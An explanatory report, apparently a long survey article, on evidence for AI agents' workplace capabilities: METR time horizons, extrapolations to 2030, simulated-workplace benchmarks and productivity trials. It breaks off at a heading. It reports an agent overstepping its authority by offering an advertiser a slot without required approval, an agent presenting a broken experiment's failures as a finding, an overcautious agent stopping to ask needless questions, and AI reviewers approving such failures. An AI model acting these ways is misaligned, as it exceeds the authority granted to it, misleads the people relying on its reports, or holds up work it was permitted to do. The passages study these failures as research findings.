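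The pace at which AI time horizons are growing is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than estimated. The analysis also varied the human times but not the choice of tasks, and METR's change of tasks in January had altered the pace by a fifth.

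Another statistical study, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), suggests that some doublings of task length are easier for AI than others. Fithian used the results of 26 AIs to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rose fairly steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise after GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks for this reason, but the growth since early 2025 is not, because the best models' time horizons already exceeded 30 minutes by then.

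### Work that is hard to check

Much of AI developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for those that succeed. This training works best when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's horizon. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. According to the paper, progress in other kinds of work might not have sped up in the same way.

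METR's November tests included some tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks, and that models were improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

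Designing a good evaluation is difficult even for specialists, so the result does not mean that agents lack the judgment for ordinary office work. But in both kinds of work, feedback can take months, which slows training by trial and error. A researcher may not learn for months whether an evaluation was worth building, and a finance department may not learn until spring whether the October overspend was temporary. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that understanding them would take much more work.

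### Extending the line to December 2030

December 2030 is 49 months after METR's November report. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double 13.6 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 12,500. If it doubled every seven months, it would double seven times, growing by a factor of 128. The table uses a starting horizon of 27 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
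|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches a work-week (40 hours) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Horizon reaches a work-month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Horizon reaches a work-year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Horizon in December 2030 | About 340,000 hours, or 170 work-years | About 3,500 hours, or 1.7 work-years |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast, and they depend heavily on the doubling time. If the faster doubling time were 10% longer, the figure for December 2030 would fall from 340,000 hours to about 140,000. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in November were about 12 hours instead of 27, every date in the faster column would be only about four months later.

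The pace may change. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. While that share is small, a developer can multiply the computing power used for reinforcement learning by moving it from other uses. Once the share is large, that computing power can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The November figure was still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. AI that speeds up its own development would make growth faster, as the earliest forecasts for 2030 assume.

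METR fits an exponential curve because that curve matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It does not use a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The past trend is therefore almost no help in predicting where the growth might stop.

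Checking the later rows of the table would also be very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With tasks of a work-year each, the same design would take 200,000 hours and, at the same hourly rate, cost more than $60 million, and the first result would take a year. Nobody could be timed on a coherent task of 170 work-years, because it is longer than anyone's career. Teams divide up such work, and beyond a few work-years the horizon stops having a clear meaning.

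### Half the time is not dependable

An agent with a long time horizon at 50% reliability still fails half the tasks of that length. It can save time if its work is quick to check, but a virtual coworker must be much more reliable, because it is supposed to finish work without close supervision.

The logistic curve can be turned around to give the length of task for any success rate:

t = h × ((1 − P)/P)^(1/k).

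If k is 1, a value chosen for simplicity, and the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on 6.75-hour tasks, 90% on three-hour tasks, and 99% on 16-minute tasks. The 99% figure is the least trustworthy. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. Real results can also be less regular than the curve. Planned Obsolescence reported that, of 19 long tasks in METR's set, Opus 4.6 succeeded at least sometimes on 14 but reliably on only four.

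Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. On the curve with k equal to 1, the 90% horizon is one-ninth as long as the 50% horizon, or a little over three doublings behind. It would therefore reach a given task length 11 months after the 50% horizon at the faster pace and 22 months after it at the slower one. Simulated workplaces more directly test a separate question, how reliably agents repeat their successes in an office setting.

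### Newcomers, clean tasks and other fields

The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, as telling MIT Technology Review that people overinterpret METR's chart in various ways. On its methods page, METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who are new to the project. Suppose the analyst who prepares the monthly budget report can reconcile the accounts in six hours, while a capable newcomer needs 16 because nobody has explained the account codes. METR would count this as a 16-hour task, so a 16-hour horizon would correspond to six hours of the regular analyst's work.

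METR also draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. AI could have a horizon of 27 hours in software and 16 minutes, a hundred times shorter, in another field.

Finally, most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. If the same were true of METR's tasks, a 50% success rate would be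 closer to 25% by the maintainers' standard.

Records from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate that METR would have measured a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' own models handled real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with the same reliability.

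The conversion probably exaggerates the gap. METR's actual November measurement was up to 27 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter than that. If it is four times shorter, as on the curve with k equal to 1, the ratio to OpenAI's figure drops from 133 to about 33. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfill, perhaps because a file is missing or the person wants something impossible. If more than a fifth of requests are like this at every length, success never reaches 80% and there is no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Still, even a gap of ten or twenty times would be consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

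### Freelance projects on which length hardly matters

All of these problems might shorten the horizon without changing the general pattern of agents progressing from short tasks to long ones. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index don't fit that pattern. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate horizons from the July 2026 results. It grouped the projects by how long each had taken a human professional and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on roughly 16% of projects. A flat rate at that level doesn't reach 50% at any project length, so the model has no 50% horizon on this work.

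The reason seems to be that a project's length doesn't reflect its difficulty for AI in the way it does for people. Agents often fail because they lack a particular ability, such as hearing the notes in a piece of music or reacting to a video game in real time, and an agent without that ability is as certain to fail at a short project that requires it as at a long one.

The evidence can't rule out a gentle decline in success as projects get longer, because Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 of the 240 projects. If the Center had split the projects into four equal groups, each success rate would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A steep decline would still have been visible, since with k equal to 1, a success rate of 35% on three-hour projects would fall to about 5% on 30-hour ones. The mix of fields may also hide a decline within individual fields. If most short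 projects were music and most long ones programming, longer projects could look easier overall even if length made programming harder. The Center accepts that the assumption holds in some fields, such as coding, and that the flat pattern may change as models improve.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which introduces research disputing METR's picture, describes that picture as a series of rapid surges, in which models go from almost never succeeding at tasks to almost always succeeding within a few years. The freelance projects show no boundary moving steadily from one-hour work to one-week work. If that pattern lasts, a company could not conclude that agents will soon handle its two-day jobs because they already handle its one-day jobs. It would have to find out which abilities each job needs.

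### Why the trend is still useful

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a line Transformer quotes while criticizing METR's graph. A good argument for that view is that models reach the top score on most benchmarks within a year or two, whereas the time horizon has covered models from GPT-2 to those of late 2026 on roughly one scale. Its growth rate has also stayed about the same through many changes to the analysis.

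Exponential growth also makes errors of a fixed size matter less over time. If agents' horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software but grows at the same rate, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the faster pace and almost four at the slower one. Someone who thinks METR's tasks are far too easy may therefore disagree with an enthusiast only about timing.

Delays from a shorter horizon and a stricter success requirement add up, however. In a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software, requiring 90% success instead of 50% shortens it another nine times on the curve used above, to less than two minutes in November 2026. By December 2030 it would be about 375 hours at the faster pace, or more than two months of full-time work, and just under four hours at the slower pace. The faster pace would bring the task claim much closer to being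 true in that field. At the slower pace, people would still have to divide the work into half-day pieces and combine the results. Both calculations assume that longer tasks are harder for AI in that field, which was not the case for the freelance projects.

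## Tests in simulated and real workplaces

Work in an organization can be hard even when every step is easy. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who has to establish the service dates of a group of colleagues after a merger. A service date is the date from which a company counts someone's years of employment, and almost anyone could work it out once they knew which rule applied. But finding the rule may require consulting a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the benefits plan administrator and some former employees. These sources may contradict one another, some of the information may be confidential, and with a deadline approaching, it matters whom the employee asks first.

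A task's technical difficulty is how hard it would be if somebody supplied the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Its organizational difficulty is how hard it is to get those things from other people or activities. A hard engineering problem with a complete specification is mostly a technical difficulty, while the service dates are mostly an organizational one. Organizational difficulty depends less on the number of people involved than on how much they depend on one another. Two people can be held up for a week if one needs the other's approval, even though ten people who work independently need little coordination.

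Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23%, claimed to include any organizational dimension, such as information scattered among several people or decisions that belong to somebody else. Even that figure overstates the coverage, because authority usually appears as a written policy and scattered information as a set of documents to reconcile, and hardly any benchmark includes work with colleagues. High scores on the other 77% are therefore weak evidence for the role claim, that agents can hold a continuing position among people who send them requests.

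### A simulated workday

TheAgentCompany, which Frank Xu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early benchmark that included coworkers. It simulates a software company with internal websites, code repositories and a chat program, and language models play the coworkers. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 30% of its 175 tasks. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) points out that each task sets up or resets its own environment, so an agent's earlier work doesn't affect its later tasks, and that the company has no history beyond the data the tasks need. The coworkers also mainly provide information.

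*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) keeps the technical work easy and makes the people around the agent the main source of difficulty. Each of its 100 tasks is one workday, and together they cover 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing and logistics. The agent starts the day without an assignment. It knows its position, name and email address, and it has a folder of material that any newcomer would receive, such as the company handbook and notes on current work. Some requests are already waiting in the inbox, a predecessor may have made promises that are now due, and colleagues send more work during the day. The agent uses copies of ordinary mail, chat, calendar and file programs.

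A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays the 482 coworkers. They need enough freedom to press the agent, withhold things from it and refuse its requests, but with complete freedom they would give different agents different tests. The researchers therefore use the model to generate what a coworker says and ordinary software to control when the coworker acts. A coworker gets a turn only when something the agent has written or changed reaches it, or when the task's script calls for one. This prevents coworkers from starting long exchanges among themselves that take the day in an unplanned direction. After each run, the software checks that every scripted event happened as written, and the researchers discard the run if any did not.

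Simulated time passes only when the agent acts, and each turn takes 30 simulated seconds however long the model needs. An agent therefore misses a deadline because it did things in the wrong order, not because its computers were slow.

The same DeepSeek model, with more time to reason, then grades the day against a list of checks. There are 566 checks, an average of between five and six per task, and about 29% of them forbid something. Each check cites the place in the simulated world where the agent could have learned what was expected. An agent passes a workday only if it passes every check. This rule is severe because an agent that passed each of six checks 93% of the time, independently, would fail more than a third of its workdays. The rule is easiest to justify for actions that nobody can undo.

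### The advertising slot

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show that an advertiser has an interest in, and the agent has to rebuild the schedule, update the listings and inform the newsroom and the control room. The advertiser's contract, which is among the agent's files, requires the sales manager's written agreement before anyone offers the advertiser a replacement slot.

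OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, worked through this day three times. It passed all 12 checks in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those two runs, it told the advertiser when to tune in and tried to retract the message later that afternoon. It still failed the check because the offer had already reached a customer. A benchmark that graded only the finished schedule could easily have passed all three runs.

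Other AI models also missed the problem. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read completed workdays, without the list of checks, and judge whether the agent had handled each day well. The models read the two failed days at the television station 30 times and approved them every time. In 19 of these readings, they described the offer and argued that it was fine. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that the director had the authority to schedule the slot.

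In a larger set of 446 runs, four of the five models objected to only 22–38% of the failed runs. When a model approved a day despite a failed check, it didn't mention the mistake in 47% of cases, described the action and called it right in 39%, and identified a problem but approved the day anyway in 14%. Unlike the automated judge of freelance projects, which overrated work whose faults it could not see, the reviewing models here often identified exactly what the agent had done but made the same mistake about who was entitled to do it. A second agent is a poor safeguard against that kind of error unless someone has written down the rule it should apply.

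### Reliability across repeated runs

The researchers ran each agent on every task three times, so success can be measured in three ways. The table shows all three measures for several models at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | Success on a single run | At least one success in three | Three successes in three (pass^3) | Cost per workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | $2.28 |
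| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | $7.54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | $1.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | $7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | $2.55 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | 17.7% | 35.5% | 5.4% | $0.09 |

The second measure suits work that a person checks before using, because they can run the agent three times and keep the best result. A coworker gets one attempt at each day's work, and its emails reach people as it sends them, so the third measure is closer to what the role claim requires. The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. Opus 5.5 solved slightly more tasks than Gemini 4 Carbon at least once, but Gemini solved many more in all three runs. With only 100 tasks, a gap of that size suggests a difference between the two models but doesn't establish one.

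If GPT-6.2 Astra had an equal 68.2% chance on every task and its failures were random, it would succeed all three times on about 32% of tasks (0.682³) and at least once on about 97% (1 − 0.318³). The real figures, 50% and 84%, are both closer to 68.2%, which means that its failures cluster in certain tasks. It passed half of the tasks all three times and failed 16% all three times. On the other 34%, where the results varied, it succeeded slightly more than half the time.

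Clustering helps employers if they can identify the dependable half of the tasks in advance, because they could then give the agent those tasks and keep the rest. But the television station task belongs to the unpredictable third, and nothing about it looks especially dangerous beforehand. In half of the 32 tasks on which Astra's results varied, the agent did something prohibited in at least one failed run.

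Three runs are also too few to prove that an agent is dependable. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task would pass three times in a row about half the time, so Astra would probably fail some of the tasks it "always" passed if it repeated them daily for a month. The share of tasks it could do 20 times without failing must be lower than 50%, but nobody has measured how much lower.

### Getting the work done and holding back

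The checks help explain the failures. The researchers classed a check as technical if the agent could pass it alone with what it had, and as organizational if the right action depended on the agent's relationship to other people. They put organizational checks on discretion and fairness, which include protecting confidences, in a separate group. They also asked 54 professionals to take the agent's place in some of the same workdays, and some of these professionals had an AI assistant to help them.

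| Kind of check | Number | Average agent | Three strongest agents | Average agent's lead over professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% | 26 points |
| Organizational, other than discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% | 21 points |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% | 1 point |

Across both organizational groups, the average agent passed 69.7%. When the strongest agents failed a run on a task with both technical and organizational checks, they passed every technical check 79% of the time. In the most common failure of discretion, an agent declined to discuss a secret but gave it away by how it hedged.

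Working alone, the professionals met 39.6% of the checks and passed only 6.2% of their workdays outright. An AI assistant raised the share of checks they met by about 20 points. But these results are poor evidence that agents already surpass people as colleagues. The professionals were new to a company they had just read about, whereas someone who has worked at a television station for three years does not have to search a contract to find out who approves an offer. They also worked on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, while the agent could read any amount of text in one 30-second turn. The professionals later explained 286 of their missed checks, and for 204 of these they thought they would, or probably would, have met the requirement in their own job.

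Comparing results across kinds of checks is more informative, because the unfair timing affected all of them. The agents' speed and ability to read without tiring gave them a large lead on the technical work but only a one-point lead on discretion. That one-point lead is uncertain, with an interval from 11 points behind to 15 ahead. However, GPT-6.2 Astra led the professionals in every category.

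For the nine models tested at two levels of reasoning effort, more reasoning cut failures on required actions by 30% but failures on forbidden ones by only 10%. Longer reasoning seems to help agents remember what they have to do more than it helps them avoid what they should not do.

Barres and colleagues also compared the results with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the 36 checks about keeping confidences, models' success correlated only weakly with the index (0.30, where 1 is a perfect correlation). On all the other checks, the correlation was 0.87. If this holds, forecasters cannot assume that models will become more discreet as quickly as they become more capable in general.

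That conclusion is fragile, however. Stronger models do keep more confidences, as the three strongest agents failed 31.4% of these checks, compared with 48.2% for the three weakest. The 36 checks come from 27 tasks, and human reviewers and the AI judge agreed least on them. When the researchers left out the models used to select the tasks and two newer versions of those models, nine remained and the difference between the correlations was no longer statistically significant. Developers can also train directly for discretion once they can measure it, so a weakness in 2026 may not last until 2030.

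### What the 50% figure represents

GPT-6.2 Astra's 50% comes from tasks selected for difficulty, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary workdays the model could handle. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and an automatic filter passed 510 of them to the researchers, who kept 100. At least one of four models had failed each of those 100 at least once during the benchmark's development. The set excludes days on which nothing prompts an agent to overstep, and a normal month presumably has many of them. If every day were as hard as these, a single agent with a 68.2% success rate would lapse on about six days in a 20-day working month.

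The task selection also puts Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek 4.1 at a disadvantage against the other models tested, because these three were used to help select the tasks.

Other possible errors look smaller. Two reviewers read each of 150 runs and agreed with the AI judge on all but eight, where the judge had been too lenient. Replacing the model that plays the coworkers with either of two others made no significant difference to the scores. Reviewers found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. But the coworkers were always language models, which may be more patient and cooperative than people. Each company is also small, and nothing carries over from one day to the next. A real advertiser who received two contradictory emails in an afternoon might stop trusting the station, and the agent would have to deal with that the following week.

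### Nine-hour days with a fixed rulebook

ORGWorld also tests whole workdays, with more emphasis on routine. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), it has 56 simulated companies, each with a nine-hour day, nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent follows company procedures to answer ordinary requests while working on a project with several departments, and new tasks can arrive at any time. It passes a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Software checks this without an AI judge.

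Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models passed less than 20%. With 56 days, the margin of error for Fable 5.2 is about 12 percentage points either way. Fable 5.2 and Gemini scored at least as well as on a single run of CoworkerBench, where they passed 57.3% and 55.3%.

The similarity is mildly reassuring because the two tests were designed independently and have different weaknesses. Barres and colleagues class ORGWorld's work as a single occupation, and its simulated colleagues speak lines its designers wrote, so they cannot do anything unexpected. But its scores do not depend on how a language model plays the colleagues or grades the work. Together, the tests are better evidence than either alone that the best agents succeed on between half and three-quarters of hard simulated days. The wide gap between the leaders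 and most other models also suggests that success on such days is recent, and that a company using an older or cheaper model would get much worse results.

### Finding the work

Much office work begins with noticing what needs doing. In *AutoBuddy*, a Microsoft study, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from doing the work. They generated six months of projects, messages and business records for a fictional company, then put an agent in the place of one employee on one date. The agent has to find the outstanding requests to that employee among old threads, requests to other people and background material, and then carry them out. The test includes 120 requests, spread over 94 of these simulated days and 44 employees.

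In one example, an engineer has to recommend which of several trained AI models to adopt. The model from Run B has the best score, but it used more training data, and a laboratory rule allows comparisons only between models trained on the same data, so the right answer is Run A. The software that built the simulated company also worked out the correct outcome from the company's records and rules, so grading doesn't require an AI judge. The grading software compares the mailboxes, documents and databases before and after the task, and doesn't use the agent's account of what it did.

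Overall scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 across 17 models, which did not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows four models that failed in different ways.

| Model | Requests found | Score on requests found | Overall score | Closed requests it mistook for open ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 19% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 13% |
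| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 100% |

The last column gives a share of the closed requests that each model listed. Weak models mostly failed to find the work, while the strongest found nearly all of it but lost points doing it. Some of their mistakes were small but would matter in an office. Opus 5.5 shared a document with one colleague but not with the three outside contacts who needed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported a list of failed jobs correctly but posted it in the chat program instead of sending the requested email.

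Grok 4.7 got a high overall score despite a serious fault. In each run it reopened about 68 requests that somebody had already answered, which didn't lower its final score because only the 120 outstanding requests count. Real colleagues would soon tire of an assistant that redid finished work and wrote to them about it.

GPT-6.1 Sol found more of the work than any other model but ended 41% of its attempts by stopping to ask a question or reporting that it was blocked. The benchmark authorizes every action in advance and nobody answers questions, so these attempts usually count as failures or earn little credit. Sometimes the agent was clearly too cautious, as when it asked for more material instead of summarizing a document that Opus 5.5 summarized perfectly every time. But many of the questions concerned two requests about the same customer account that seemed to follow conflicting rules,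 and a sensible new employee might have asked about those too.

Chen and colleagues therefore penalize agents for asking unnecessary questions, while CoworkerBench penalizes them for going ahead when they should have asked. Making an agent bolder could raise its score on the first test and lower it on the second. A good coworker has to know when to ask. For the October budget report, it should ask facilities again when their figure covers September, but reconcile the accounts without asking anyone. Performing well on both tests would be much stronger evidence for the role claim than leading on only one.

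### Epoch AI's own work

Simulated companies allow many tests at low cost, but a real organization can judge an agent by its own standards. The research group Epoch AI began testing agents on its own work in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to get them to do some of his regular duties, as he described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task, but Ho forecast that they would no longer do so by the end of the decade.

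In October the group published a larger test with 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each of six models received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers graded the results with rubrics based on what they would require from an employee, so that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

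Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, both 65%. In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, also fell short of the standard for employees. A company therefore cannot rely on a general ranking and has to test agents on its own work.

An agent that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A report like that can still meet many items in a rubric by having clear charts, correct arithmetic and tidy prose, even though its main conclusion is wrong.

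Nobody knows in advance where the remaining 35% is, so an employee also has to read the whole report to find the bad experiment, which may use up the time that delegation saved. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or returned all of these results if a person had submitted them. In one design task, Fable 5.1 put too much information in its chart even after studying many examples of Epoch's style, whereas the group's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment.

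These tests are more realistic than the simulations because the tasks come from actual work, the requirements are the ones staff face, and the graders know what the organization needs. But there are only 11 tasks. If a model's score typically varies by 20 points from one task to another, its average has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Each model also had only one attempt, and in CoworkerBench the best agent's results varied between runs on a third of the tasks. Epoch's staff were judging whether AI could do their own jobs, which are more open-ended than most office work. A company whose employees mainly process invoices might well get a different result.

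Epoch's test also removes most of the organizational difficulty. The agents had no colleagues to consult and no approvals to obtain, so they failed mainly for lack of technical skill and judgment. CoworkerBench has difficult colleagues but easy work. An agent in a real job would face difficult colleagues and difficult work together, and would probably have fewer good days than either test implies. None of these tests follows an agent for the months that the role claim requires. The longest simulated workday lasts nine hours, and even AutoBuddy, which has six months of company history, starts the agent afresh on each date.

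By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work and removed the task from the test. The average score is therefore a misleading measure of progress, because tasks are removed once an agent masters them and harder ones may replace them. The average could stay near 65% for several years even as Epoch automated many tasks. A better measure would be the number of tasks Epoch removes because it no longer needs a person to do them.

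## Controlled trials with people at work

A test of an agent working alone, like Epoch AI's, can show whether its work is good enough, but not how much time it saves the people around it. Comparing employees who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. If the quickest analysts in a finance department are also the first to try an agent, they will finish their budget reports early with or without it. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly decide who gets the AI, or which tasks people may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the groups will be about equally quick, experienced and enthusiastic. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the AI, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of such trials, explains.

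Most trials randomize access to a tool that helps a worker. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a typical one at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service workers saw a box of replies suggested by AI, and the rest worked without it. People answered the customers in both groups, so the trial could measure how much the suggestions helped, but not what would happen if AI answered them. Companies find this kind of trial easy to run because nobody's responsibilities change and workers can ignore bad suggestions. Such trials measure augmentation, so they provide only indirect evidence about the claim that agents will replace most of the hours in an occupation.

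### Experienced programmers in early 2025

METR's first trial with software developers ran from February to June 2025, so it tested tools that are now old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took two hours on average.

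The researchers randomized tasks rather than people, so they could compare each developer with themselves, which matters in such a small group. They also fixed the list of tasks in advance, which avoided a weakness of studies that count lines of code or completed tasks. Those counts can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

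Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could judge fairly well which tasks would be long even though they misjudged AI's effect.

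Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting for the model and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the size of the projects and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well.

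That last finding helps reconcile the trial with METR's time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour is based on how long tasks take people new to a project, whereas the developers in this trial had helped build theirs. The researchers said that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results that February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. AI now cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include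 no effect.

The researchers think these figures understate AI's benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total by 20%, from ten hours to eight. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, AI cuts the total for the remaining seven by only about 7%, from seven hours to six and a half. The trial correctly measures AI's effect on those seven tasks but understates its effect on all ten, because random assignment cannot correct for tasks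 left out of the trial.

Other problems arose after tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest ones, working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else while an agent ran. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tasks they disliked.

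The evidence for a speedup is therefore suggestive at best. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", but METR's fuller account calls them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The second description fits the intervals better. METR's belief that AI had begun to help these developers rests partly on conversations with them, and the first trial showed how unreliable developers' impressions could be.

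Surveys have the same problem. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between belief and measurement. An early look at some respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. Value also differs from speed, since using AI to quickly write reports that nobody needs adds little value.

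One way around the refusals is to let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The design also stops participants from choosing convenient tasks, since they all do the same one. But it measures the gain from a newer model, not the gain from having AI at all, and it used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work that suits AI best.

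### An agent that answers customers

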